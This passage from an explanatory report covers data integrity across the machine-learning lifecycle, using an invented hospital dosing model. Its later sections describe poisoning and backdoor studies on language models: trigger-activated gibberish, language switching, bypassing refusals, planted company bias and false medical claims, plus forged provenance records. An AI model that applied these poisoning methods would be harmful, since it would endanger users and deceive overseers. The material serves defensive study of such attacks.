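# Data integrity across the machine-learning data lifecycle

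## What data integrity means and how data moves through a machine-learning system

Data integrity is the degree to which people can trust data because they know the data's origin and history, and because nothing has changed the data unexpectedly. The idea is older than machine learning, and banks, hospitals and airlines depend on it. It matters particularly in machine learning because a model gets its behaviour from data. A programmer writes the rules of an ordinary program, but in a machine-learning system a training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the output fits a large set of examples. Someone who alters the examples therefore alters the system without touching its code. A broken sensor or a careless unit conversion can do the same by accident.

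*The Intelligence Community Data Management Lexicon* (2022), a glossary from the U.S. Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), defines integrity in two parts. The first is "the degree to which data can be trusted due to its provenance, pedigree, lineage" and its conformance with rules about how data relate to other data. The second concerns data in transit, which keep their integrity to the extent that they have "verifiably not been changed unexpectedly" by a person, program or device. *AI Data Security* (May 2025), joint guidance from the U.S. National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, repeats this definition.

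The three nouns in the first part overlap. ODNI uses provenance for the origin of data and the history of who held them, lineage for their path from the source to their present location, including every alteration on the way, and pedigree for the record of quality assessments and processing steps. In a broad sense, provenance covers all three, as the record of where data came from and what people or programs did to them. A rule about relationships might require every prescription in a database to refer to a patient on the register.

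In the second part, "unexpectedly" allows for planned changes, so a team that crops its images on purpose and records the crop has not damaged their integrity. "Verifiably" means that even an unaltered file does not qualify unless someone can check that it is unaltered.

### Integrity, quality, confidentiality and availability

An invented example helps to separate integrity from its neighbours. Suppose a hospital group builds a model that answers clinicians' questions about medicines, such as doses and interactions. The group draws on four sources:

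- web text, from which the underlying model learned general language and a good deal of medicine;
- labels from contractors, who write correct answers to sample questions and judge which of two answers is better;
- logs from the group's own pharmacies, with the drug, dose, patient and date for each item dispensed;
- a retrieval store, which is a collection of documents, here mostly dosing guidelines, that the model searches and reads while answering.

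Changing 5 mg to 50 mg in a stored guideline without approval is a failure of integrity. If the guideline is authentic and unaltered but three years out of date, it fails on quality, which ODNI defines by accuracy, completeness, timeliness, consistency with requirements and relevance "for a given use". Confidentiality fails when a pharmacy log with patients' names reaches a contractor who has no right to see it, even if the log is correct. Availability fails when the retrieval store is offline when a doctor asks a question. The U.S. Code's *Title 44* distinguishes the three security properties in the same way, defining integrity as "guarding against improper information modification or destruction", confidentiality as preserving authorized restrictions on access and disclosure, and availability as timely and reliable access.

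The line between integrity and quality is less settled. ODNI lists integrity as one dimension of quality, next to accuracy and completeness. *The Age of Integrity*, from security specialist Bruce Schneier's weblog Schneier on Security, gives integrity a narrow meaning, protection against tampering, and a broad one that includes accuracy. Under the broad meaning, data must be correct from collection to deletion, so a system that cannot guarantee accurate data has suffered an integrity breach even if nobody manipulated anything. If a thermometer reads two degrees high and its readings arrive unaltered with a full record of their origin, that is an integrity failure only under the broad meaning.

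The narrower usage is more helpful to someone protecting a dataset, because checking whether data has changed and checking whether it is accurate require different methods. Comparing a file with an earlier copy can show that nothing changed, but not that the file was ever right. Comparing a sample of pharmacy logs with patients' charts tests the logs' accuracy, but doesn't show who has edited them. Corruption means any change or error, accidental or deliberate, that makes data untrustworthy, so it includes both the bad thermometer's readings and the edits to the guideline.

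### The data life cycle

Jeannette Wing, a computer scientist at Columbia University, describes the path of data as a life cycle. The National Academies' *Empowering the Defense Acquisition Workforce to Improve Mission Outcomes Using Data Science* (2021) lists her phases as generation, collection, processing, storage, management, analysis, visualization and interpretation, with privacy and ethics as concerns in every phase. Wing was interested in how people extract value from data, and her list is more detailed than an account of integrity needs. Management can join storage, since whoever keeps the data usually also controls who may change them. Analysis and visualization can join interpretation, because all three draw something out of data that earlier stages have already fixed. That leaves five stages: generation, collection, processing, storage and interpretation.

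| Stage | Wing's phases | In a machine-learning system | In the invented hospital group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | Generation | Sensors, people and other models produce records | Pharmacists enter what they dispense; websites publish drug information |
| Collection | Collection | Teams crawl, buy or export data; people add labels and ratings | Contractors label sample questions; pharmacies export their logs |
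| Processing | Processing | Programs clean, merge and convert data, then split them into training and test sets | A script puts all doses into milligrams |
| Storage | Storage, management | Teams keep versions, control access and record history | The group holds its training sets and its retrieval store |
| Interpretation | Analysis, visualization, interpretation | Training, testing, run-time use, and the conclusions people draw | The model answers a doctor; managers read its test score |

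Labelling does not fit neatly into any such scheme. *Ten Research Challenge Areas in Data Science* (Wing, 2020) mentions it with data cleaning among the early tasks that are still labour-intensive and tedious. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) divides the life of a language model into 32 stages and gives labelling its own stage because it exposes the data to human manipulation in a way that automated steps do not. Labelling fits best under collection, because a label is a new piece of data that a person supplies. The retrieval store is also hard to place, because the group keeps it like any other stored data but the model reads it at run time, long after training has ended.

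The stages form a loop. The National Academies committee stresses that people return to earlier phases to correct errors, and that results prompt new questions and new data. In machine learning, a model's outputs and its users' reactions may also become training data. In the hospital group, a doctor accepts a dose that the model suggested, the pharmacy dispenses it, the log records it, and next year's model trains on the log. A wrong dose then enters the training data as an apparent example of what doctors prescribe. Batzolis and colleagues point out that hostile users can exploit the same route by submitting feedback that enters the next round of training. The NSA therefore wants user feedback held to the same security standards as the original training data.

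### How a model takes in data

Developers usually train a large language model in several steps, and each step draws on different data.

In pretraining, the first stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text in a very large collection, much of it from the web. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make the fragments that actually came next more likely. The model learns errors in the text the same way it learns grammar and facts.

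Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, often instructions paired with good responses. The contractors' example answers about medicines would enter at this stage.

In training on preference data, a person or another model picks the better of two outputs, and training then makes outputs of the preferred kind more likely. Developers often do this through a reward model, a second model that learns to predict the judgements. Batzolis and colleagues separate this step from fine-tuning because the curators of the instruction pairs can corrupt fine-tuning, whereas the people who rank answers or train the reward model can corrupt preference training.

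Testing measures the trained model on examples it should not have seen in training. At run time the parameters normally stay fixed, so an error in a document in the retrieval store can make an answer wrong without changing the model. Correcting the document removes the source of the error. An error learned in pretraining cannot be fixed this way because it is in the model's parameters.

### Accident, poisoning and misuse

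Data integrity can fail without an attacker. Schneier on Security's *The AI Agents of Tomorrow Need Data Integrity* gives two examples. NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter burned up in 1999 because one program calculated thrust in pound-seconds and another expected newton-seconds, and in 2023 a corrupted database file forced the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration to halt all departing flights. Neither case involved a learned model, but a training pipeline also converts units and reads database files, and its failures may be less visible because a model trained on wrong doses still produces fluent answers.

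Poisoning is the deliberate corruption of data to change how a model behaves. The attacker may want to worsen the model's performance overall or to create a backdoor, which is behaviour that the model learns from poisoned data and shows only when a chosen input, called the trigger, is present. For example, someone might publish web pages that always pair an unusual product name with a dangerous dose. If the attack worked, the hospital group's model would answer normally until a question contained that name. An ordinary test would probably miss the backdoor because testers have no reason to include the trigger.

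Misuse means using data without permission, or for a purpose that their quality or origin does not support. It does not change the data themselves. Schneier on Security gives the example of a smart speaker that records family conversations to build advertising profiles. Even if the recordings are accurate, this use violates the expectations under which people spoke. Misuse of pharmacy logs can be less obvious. The logs record which drugs were dispensed, so an analyst who treats them as a record of which drugs patients took draws a conclusion that the data do not support.

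It is hard to tell an accident from an attack by the symptoms alone. The NSA's rule of thumb for deployed systems is that gradual change more likely means drift, the ordinary movement of incoming data away from the training data, while abrupt and dramatic change more likely means an attack. But the NSA also lists a switch from miles to kilometres in an upstream data source as a cause of drift, and that can happen overnight. A patient attacker could also make changes slowly. The speed of a change is a reason to investigate, but finding the cause usually requires knowing the data's provenance, meaning who supplied it and what happened to it afterwards.

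Cryptographic hashes and digital signatures make part of that record checkable. A cryptographic hash is a short string that a fixed procedure computes from a file. Changing a single character of the file gives a completely different string, and finding a second file with the same string is infeasible in practice. Anyone who has a trustworthy copy of the original hash can recompute it to see whether the file has changed. A digital signature also ties the file to a signer, who uses a secret key to produce a code for it. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that content. The NSA's guidance recommends ten practices, including hashes for data in storage and in transit, and signatures on original datasets and each later revision.

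Both tools protect data only from the moment someone applies them. If the poisoned page was already in the web crawl when the hospital group computed its hashes, every later check will pass. Later checks will also pass if a pharmacist mistyped a dose before the log was signed off. Schneier on Security makes a similar point about encryption: "Encrypting corrupted data just locks in errors."

### Why a trained model is harder to repair than a database

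When the hospital group finds a false row in a database, it can delete the row or restore an earlier version of the database. Any reports already copied from the database will also need correcting. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems in that field, says that personal data is straightforward to remove from a dataset, but that the difficulty starts once a model has trained on it.

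The reason lies in what training keeps. In simplified form, training on a dataset D looks for the parameters θ that make the total error smallest:

θ(D) = arg min over θ of Σ ℓ(θ, z), summing over every example z in D

Here ℓ(θ, z) is the model's error on one example. Before training, the team can easily remove a set of bad examples M by dropping their terms from the sum. After training, only θ is left, and no single number in it belongs to a single example. Each training step may have changed many parameters slightly, and each later step started from the resulting values. *Models Designed to Forget* (2026) describes the details of individual examples and the general patterns as "fused into a monolithic set of static weights", where weights are the model's parameters.

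The group wants θ(D \ M), the model it would have had without the bad examples. The sure way to get it is to retrain from scratch on the remaining data. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) calls this often impractical because repeating it for every request takes too many resources. Researchers therefore look for less demanding methods that adjust the existing parameters, a field known as machine unlearning.

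Training may also discard the information needed to repair a model. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, study repairs that use only the trained model and the examples to forget. They show that different datasets can produce the same model but require very different models after the same examples are removed. In an invented example, a model stores only the lowest dose marked unsafe in its training data. The doses marked unsafe are 30, 40 and 90 mg in one hospital's data and 30, 80 and 90 mg in another's, so both models store 30. If the 30 mg record turns out to be a typing error at both hospitals, the corrected threshold should be 40 mg at the first and 80 mg at the second, but someone with only the stored 30 and the faulty record cannot tell which threshold is correct.

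Radić and colleagues find that handling arbitrary deletions for simple threshold learners of this sort can require as much information as the entire dataset. These limits concern what a method can guarantee for particular learning algorithms, and they do not rule out a useful approximate repair of a large language model. But they give the hospital group a strong reason to keep a version of its training data that it can verify after training ends.

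The group must also decide how much to remove. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, use "untraining" for undoing the influence of specific examples and "unlearning" for removing the wider class those examples came from. If the attacker published two hundred planted web pages and the group has found forty, perfect untraining on the forty leaves the influence of the other hundred and sixty in the model.

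## Setting the integrity requirements for each stage

Removing the effects of bad data from a trained model may not work, so it is better to reject the data before training. To do that, a team needs testable requirements. "The pharmacy logs must be accurate" is too vague, because two people could inspect the same logs and disagree about whether they pass. A testable requirement specifies a property, a way to measure it, a threshold, a person responsible for it, and the evidence that person must keep.

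Laws usually don't set measurable targets for data quality. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), for example, requires personal data to be "accurate and, where necessary, kept up to date". In *Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality*, Wang, Irion and colleagues (2026) point out that engineers tend to treat accuracy as a number to maximise, while the law requires data to be accurate enough for their purpose. They recommend a written contract for each dataset that states its purpose, legal basis and measurable targets, with automatic checks that block deployment when the data miss a target.

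The threshold determines how much checking the team has to do. Suppose the hospital group will accept wrong doses in at most 0.5% of its log entries. A pharmacist checks a random sample of n entries and finds no errors. If the true error rate were p, the chance of such a clean sample would be

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the error rate were 0.5%, a sample of 600 would contain no errors about 5% of the time, so a clean sample of that size is good evidence that the rate is below 0.5%. A clean sample of 100 is very weak evidence, because it would occur about 61% of the time at the same error rate.

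The same sample is unlikely to catch a small number of entries planted by an attacker. If someone has planted 200 false entries among a million, p is 0.0002, and a sample of 600 misses all of them about 89% of the time. The log would also meet the accuracy requirement, since 0.02% is far below 0.5%. Whether so few entries could alter a model is a separate question, but because these checks can miss them, integrity requirements need their own conditions about who could write an entry and whether anyone has changed it since.

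### Requirements for the hospital group

The hospital and the thresholds in this table are invented. A real group would set the thresholds according to the harm a wrong dose could do.

| Stage | Quality dimensions | Pass condition | Owner | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | Accuracy, known author | Every log entry names the drug, dose, unit, patient, pharmacist and time; a random sample of 600 entries matches the patients' charts | Chief pharmacist | Sampled entries, matching charts, reviewer's name |
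| Collection | Provenance, relevance, coverage | Every source has a named supplier, a date and a written permission; every drug on the hospital's list has at least 20 sample questions; two contractors label each question independently and a pharmacist settles disagreements | Data acquisition lead | Register of sources, permissions, both original labels |
| Processing | Consistency, completeness | Rows in equal rows out plus rows rejected; every accepted dose is in milligrams; no patient appears in both training and test sets | Data engineer | Script version, row counts, rejected rows, reviewer's name |
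| Storage | Unchanged content, traceability | Every file matches its recorded hash before each training run; two people approve each change to a guideline | Operations engineer | List of hashes, access log, approvals |
| Interpretation | Timeliness, fitness for the purpose | Every guideline the model can retrieve is the current approved version; no report treats drugs dispensed as drugs taken | Clinical safety lead | Test results, version of each document behind an answer |

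Data can meet a pass condition and still have a problem. Pharmacists measure insulin in units, so a script that accepts only milligrams would reject every insulin entry. The row counts would still add up, but the model would learn nothing about insulin doses from the logs, so someone who knows medicines has to look at the rejected rows.

That affects the choice of owners. *SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a framework for building security into machine-learning operations, defines eight roles, including a data engineer who manages the data pipeline and a security engineer who runs tests and responds to incidents. None of them is an expert in what the data describe. The hospital group needs one, because a security engineer can't tell a rare high dose from a typing error.

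The web text is the hardest source to fit into the table because the group didn't collect it. Another organisation used it to train a model, which the group then obtained. The NSA recommends that developers of such models certify that their training data contained no known compromised data. The word "known" makes this certification much weaker, because a developer who never checked the data could still sign it honestly.

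### Two classic models of integrity

*Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), which Kenneth Biba wrote at MITRE for the U.S. Air Force, set out one set of formal rules for protecting integrity. An earlier military model, Bell–LaPadula, protected secrecy by stopping people from reading above their clearance and secret information from flowing down to lower levels. Biba reversed these rules to protect integrity. Every person, program and data item gets an integrity level, and under his strict policy a program may not read data below its own level or write to data above it.

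Biba also offered a more flexible version, the low-water mark policy. Here a program may read anything, but its level drops to that of the lowest item it has read. Because it still cannot write above its own level, whatever it produces ranks no higher than its worst input:

I(output) ≤ min( I(program), I(input 1), …, I(input n) )

where I is the integrity level. His third option, the ring policy, lets programs read anything without losing their level and restricts only writing. Most training pipelines in effect work this way. Engineers control who may write to the training set but let the training program read whatever is in it.

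Suppose the hospital group gives web text level 1, contractors' labels level 2, pharmacy logs level 3 and approved guidelines level 4. Under the low-water mark policy, a model pretrained on web text and fine-tuned on the logs has level 1. Its answers also have level 1, even when it takes them from a level 4 guideline. The model therefore may not edit guidelines or fill in the pharmacy log by itself.

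The policy is a poor way to rate models, though. Every language model pretrained on the open web gets the lowest level, however carefully its developer filtered the text, so the level can't help anyone choose between two such models. Because the policy takes the minimum, adding one web page to a million reviewed documents lowers the level as much as adding a million web pages would. This would be more reasonable if a few documents were enough to change a model's behaviour, but even then the level would not show which behaviour had changed.

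David Clark and David Wilson (1987), in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, based their model on accounting, where companies protect ledgers by restricting how they can change. In the model, protected data change only through well-formed transactions, which are procedures certified to take the data from one valid state to another. The standard example is double-entry bookkeeping, in which each entry in one account needs a matching entry in another, so a missing entry is easy to notice. Separate procedures check that the data are in a valid state, and each transaction leaves a record in an append-only log.

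Their other principle is separation of duties. The clerk who orders goods does not also approve the payment, so fraud requires two people to cooperate. Likewise, the person who certifies a procedure is not allowed to run it.

Clark and Wilson also allow data to gain trust, which Biba's basic rules do not. Input from outside starts as unprotected data, and a certified procedure either converts it into protected data or rejects it. The hospital's import script could be such a procedure, checking that the patient is on the register and that the unit makes sense for the drug, then logging what it did. Someone other than the engineer who wrote the script would certify it, and a contractor would not approve their own labels.

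This works for pharmacy logs because the group can define a valid entry. It works much less well for web text, because no general procedure short of expert review can certify that a page about a medicine is correct. Training is a bigger problem. Nobody knows how to define a valid set of parameters, so nobody can certify that a training run preserves validity. Tests only sample the model's behaviour, which gives much weaker assurance than certification. The group can apply Clark and Wilson's rules to the data before training and to whatever the model's output is allowed to change afterwards, but for training itself it has only a record of what went in.

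### Who can reach the data

How strict a requirement should be also depends on who might try to break it. Batzolis and colleagues describe each stage by the actors who can reach it, the artefacts exposed there (such as labels or model files) and the access that connects the two. They start a new stage wherever one of these changes enough to alter the security concerns. Their four classes of actor look like this in the hospital group:

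| Actor | Exposed artefact | Access | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| External adversary | Public web pages, outside software | No legitimate access; works indirectly | Publishes false dosing pages for crawlers to collect |
| Insider | Labels, preference judgements | Privileged access to development data | A contractor marks dangerous answers as better |
| Supply-chain intermediary | Models and software on their way to the user | Runs a download platform or maintains a library | A maintainer alters the library that reads pharmacy exports |
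| End user | Questions and feedback | Valid account and permitted interface | A user keeps rating a wrong dose as helpful |

Checking file hashes before training would reveal that someone had altered a stored file, but not that a contractor had written a false label, because contractors are authorized to write labels. Having two contractors label each question helps if one is dishonest, but fails if they collude. The threat model also leaves out accidents, such as a tired pharmacist mislabeling a question, so the requirements can't come from it alone.

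The evidence also needs protection. Batzolis and colleagues note that attackers can alter provenance records to disguise poisoned data, and that very detailed records can leak information about the infrastructure. In their example, an attacker who controls the automated deployment pipeline changes the version records so that a poisoned model appears to have passed its tests, then suppresses the alerts. The hospital group should therefore keep its evidence where the people running the pipeline cannot edit it.

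Batzolis and colleagues also mapped the life cycle against provisions from the EU AI Act, the risk management framework of the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Of the 33 provisions that they tied to a particular part of the life cycle, 11 concern data and model development, and 10 of those shape decisions, such as which data to collect. The other 22 apply from the point when the model is handed over for distribution, and all of them require evidence, such as documentation, logs or incident reports. By then the choices about data have already shaped the model's parameters. When a data team hands its provenance records to the model team, no outside body checks that they are complete, so an organisation could have faultless deployment paperwork for a model trained on data that nobody verified.

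The researchers call their mapping interpretive and accept that other analysts might place some provisions elsewhere. They go too far when they describe enforcement as absent in the early stages, because providers face the same fines for breaking the AI Act's rules on training data as for breaking its rules on later stages. Their narrower point about the lack of an outside check is more convincing.

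### What the standards and laws demand

The NSA's joint guidance is voluntary and mostly describes mechanisms. Three of its ten practices deal directly with integrity: the hashing and signing already mentioned, and the use of reliable sources with tracked provenance. The other seven are trusted computing infrastructure, data classification with access controls, encryption, secure storage, privacy-preserving techniques, secure deletion and regular risk assessments. Several of these mainly protect confidentiality, although access controls also limit who can alter data. A team that follows all ten practices would still have to decide for itself how many wrong doses are acceptable.

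The EU AI Act is binding, but its strictest duties cover only systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 10 is mostly about data quality. It requires the data used to train, validate and test these systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. Providers must also look for biases and try to reduce them. Article 15, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, deals with deliberate corruption. It requires providers to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including data poisoning.

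Neither article applies yet. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports two new dates: 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. A tool that recommends doses would probably belong to the second group.

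The ISO/IEC 5259 series of international standards on data quality for analytics and machine learning covers terminology, quality measures, management requirements, processes (including labelling) and governance. It helps a team define "completeness" as a ratio that two people would calculate the same way, but the team still chooses the minimum ratio it will accept.

Regulated medicine has an older test for records, called ALCOA. Data should be attributable to the person or instrument that recorded them, legible, contemporaneous (recorded when the event happened), original (the first record or a verified copy) and accurate. Later versions add that records should be complete, consistent, enduring and available. ALCOA is particularly useful at the generation stage. If a pharmacist fills in the log from memory at the end of a shift, the entries are not contemporaneous and fail the test. Most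 web text would also fail, since a crawled page seldom shows who wrote it or what the writer had observed. The hospital group can use ALCOA to decide which of its sources deserve more trust, but not to repair the others.

### What practitioners do

The survey by Wang, Irion and colleagues gives some idea of how data teams behave in practice. Mainly in November 2024, the researchers sent an anonymous questionnaire to contacts at more than 50 organisations in the EU, asked them to pass it on, and posted it in online communities. Of the 250 people who started it, 185 in 24 countries gave usable answers. The questions described everyday tasks and did not mention legal obligations, so that respondents would not feel pressure to claim compliance.

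When asked what they do about data quality, 66% of respondents chose filling in missing values, 54% matching data to the project's goals and 50% verifying accuracy. The most common problems were missing critical values, at 43%, and poor documentation, at 41%. Filling a gap with an estimate may make a dataset more complete, but if nobody documents it, the dataset's integrity suffers because a later user can't tell an estimated dose from a recorded one.

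The most common reason respondents gave for fixing data was the effect on model performance, which 68% chose. Concern about performance is a weak motive for catching a backdoor, which ordinary tests would probably miss. Half of the respondents whose teams handle personal data knew about privacy-enhancing technologies, but only 41% of those who knew about them felt responsible for using them. People who worked with legal teams were familiar with 3.8 aspects of personal data protection on average, compared with 1.9 for the rest. The contact may not explain this difference, because organisations with stricter duties may employ more lawyers and better-informed engineers.

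Teams that worked to represent groups fairly were more likely to report bias as an unsolved problem (a correlation of 0.58). Wang, Irion and colleagues think teams probably adopt such measures where bias is already visible or severe, so the correlation is not evidence that the measures fail.

The sample came through personal networks, and 29.5% of respondents worked for organisations with more than 1,000 employees, so the percentages may not hold for small firms. The questionnaire's options came from nine dimensions of data quality. None of these deals specifically with poisoning, so the survey can't show how many teams check for it.

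### What vulnerability counts record

Counting known security flaws at each stage would be a convenient way to set priorities. In *SoK*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this for software used with large language models. They gathered 4,157 reports from public vulnerability databases, security companies and huntr, a platform that pays people for finding flaws in AI software. After removing duplicates and irrelevant reports and reading the rest by hand, they had 529 vulnerabilities from 2023 and 2024, across 75 projects and 13 life-cycle stages.

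| Layer | Vulnerabilities | Share | Largest stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 37 | 7.0% | Data indexing, 21 |
| Model | 226 | 42.7% | Logging and model operations, 124 |
| Application | 266 | 50.3% | Applications and user interfaces, 210 |

The data layer has only 37 reported vulnerabilities, of which 29 are in indexing tools and vector databases, which help a system find stored documents, and 8 are in data pipelines. This low count doesn't establish that the layer is safe, because the totals depend on where people looked. Huntr supplied 397 of the 597 reports that the researchers read by hand, and four projects account for 178 of the final 529, about a third. A project with many reported flaws may be badly written, or it may have attracted more bug bounty hunters.

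More fundamentally, these reports describe flaws in software. Each one identifies a program, explains how to exploit it and, ideally, leads to a corrected version. A false web page about a medicine doesn't belong in such a database, because the crawler that collected it worked as its programmers intended. The same is true of a contractor's dishonest label. Wang, Zhao and colleagues studied the software because they thought earlier research had concentrated on attacks such as backdoors and neglected the systems around the model.

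Software flaws can still give attackers access to the data. The count includes 130 cases of path traversal, in which an attacker gets a program to reach files outside the folder it should use. One such flaw, in the model-serving program TorchServe, allowed an attacker to upload an archive that wrote files elsewhere on the machine. An attacker could use a flaw like that to change a training set if the flaw gave access to the files. The 124 flaws in logging and operations tools also matter because many teams use such tools to record what went into a training run.

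Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025) used other sources and got a different result. In *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, they collected 93 threats, 38 from two incident databases and 55 from research papers. They list data collection among the most targeted phases, together with training, testing and inference (the running of a trained model). But when they examined 854 software repositories, the most frequent flaws were ordinary ones such as denial of service, poor input checking and buffer overflows. Their threat count has its own bias, because more than half of it reflects what researchers chose to publish, and they used a language model to extract the details. Neither study measures how often anyone corrupts a training set.

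## How much corrupted data it takes to change a model

A random check of the hospital group's pharmacy log would probably miss 200 false entries among a million. Their effect on a model depends heavily on whether they agree with one another.

Suppose the log holds 1,000 correct entries of 5 mg for some drug, plus 50 typing errors. The wrong doses vary, with 3 mg in one entry and 55 mg in another. A model that learns to predict the dose would put about 95% of its probability on 5 mg and about a thousandth on each wrong value. Now suppose an attacker writes the 50 false entries instead, giving the dose as 50 mg and adding the same odd phrase in each. The correct dose is as common in the log as before, but every entry with that phrase gives the dose as 50 mg. The 1,000 correct entries don't contradict this pattern, because none of them contains the phrase.

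Statisticians make a similar distinction between random error and bias. A footnote in the NSA's guidance describes random error as something that "balances out on the average", whereas bias distorts a result systematically. Accidental errors can also be systematic. If a script multiplies every dose from one pharmacy by 1,000, the entries are all wrong in the same way, and a model can learn them as easily as it learns entries planted by an attacker.

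Scattered errors still do some harm. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, replaced part of the pretraining data with random poison and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. Their measure was perplexity, which is low when a model gives high probability to the text that actually comes next:

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) Σ ln pₜ )

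Here T is the number of tokens (the fragments into which a model divides text) and pₜ is the probability that the model gave to token t. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/50 would have a perplexity of 50. If ε is the poisoned share of the data, the relative rise in perplexity was roughly

Δ(ε) ≈ C εᵃ

The constants C and a changed with the size of the model and over the course of training, so the result does not give a single share of random errors that every model can tolerate. Random errors can also make training diverge, meaning that the model's error grows instead of settling. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026), researchers mixed random tokens into text from the pretraining data of Meta's Llama 4. The choice of tokens made almost no difference to whether training diverged.

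The poisoned share is a sensible measure for this kind of general damage. Halder and colleagues used larger shares than backdoor researchers do, because an attacker who wants a backdoor doesn't need to degrade the model's general performance.

### The 250-document result

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, to poison a model. Under that assumption, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested the assumption by training 72 models from scratch in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

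The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a given amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, making eight combinations of model and dataset. They poisoned each combination with 100, 250 or 500 documents placed at random in the data, and repeated every run with three random seeds.

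The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger. Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The pattern for the model to learn was that random tokens always follow the trigger.

To test the backdoor, the researchers had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. Gibberish has a high perplexity because its tokens are hard to predict. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack, since the text was noticeably worse above that level.

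The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, with perplexity up by more than 200 by the end of training. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the 12 billion training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% of the 260 billion for the largest model. The attack worked about equally well even though the poisoned share fell by a factor of more than 20.

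Souly and colleagues then tried a different backdoor, which switched the output from English to German. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a saved midpoint and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples used in training. When they packed many poisoned examples into the same batch (the group of examples used for one adjustment of the parameters), the attack required more of them. The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour.

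Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them, and found that raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. With OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and the German backdoor, the attack's success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000. The number needed did depend on the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the model, and ranged from about 20 at the highest rate they tried to about 90 at the lowest.

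*The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports a similar threshold of about 50 poisoned examples for another fine-tuning backdoor, across training sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and models of 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. Above that threshold, the models nearly always answered "Sure" to harmful requests containing the trigger, but they went on to give harmful content only 60–80% of the time.

### Planting a claim

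An attacker may also want a model to favour a false claim consistently, without a trigger. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted short passages that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with the passages making up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. For each pair of companies, they used 40 passages in training and held back 20 for testing. They then compared the probability a model gave to a statement favouring the attacker's company with the probability it gave to the same statement with the names swapped.

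The clean version of the largest model preferred the attacker's company 52.5% of the time. Poisoning raised this to 63.7% at the lowest share of poisoned data and 71.5% at the highest. Graf and colleagues report only these shares, but we can calculate the number of poisoned tokens because their models trained on about 40 tokens per parameter. The table pairs runs with similar numbers of poisoned tokens.

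| Model size (parameters) | Poisoned share | Poisoned tokens | Shift after pretraining | Shift after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | +9.5 points | +5.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | +11.1 points | +1.5 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | +18.6 points | +7.4 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | +17.6 points | +2.7 points |

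After pretraining, runs with similar numbers of corrupted passages had similar shifts, even though the passages' share of the training data differed by a factor of ten. When the share was the same, at 0.01%, the shift was 9.5 points in the smaller model and 17.6 in the larger. This agrees with Souly and colleagues' finding, but the comparison can't separate the effect of the number of passages from that of model size, because a larger model may learn more from each passage.

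Instruction tuning, a form of fine-tuning that here used only clean examples, removed most of the bias in the larger models. At the 0.1% share, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift, and the two largest kept less than 15%. The remaining shift in those two was at most 3.3 points, which could easily be noise in a test this small.

In a study closer to the hospital group's problem, Alber, Yang and colleagues planted false medical claims in a popular training dataset (*Nature Medicine*, January 2025). AHRQ PSNet, a U.S. government patient-safety site, summarises the study in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025). According to NYU Langone, the researchers' institution, corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly raised the risk of medical harm, and the usual medical benchmarks did not detect the poisoned models. The researchers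 also built a checker that compares a model's answers with a database of medical relationships. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content in a simulation, but that figure does not count correct answers that it wrongly flagged.

### Why the thresholds differ

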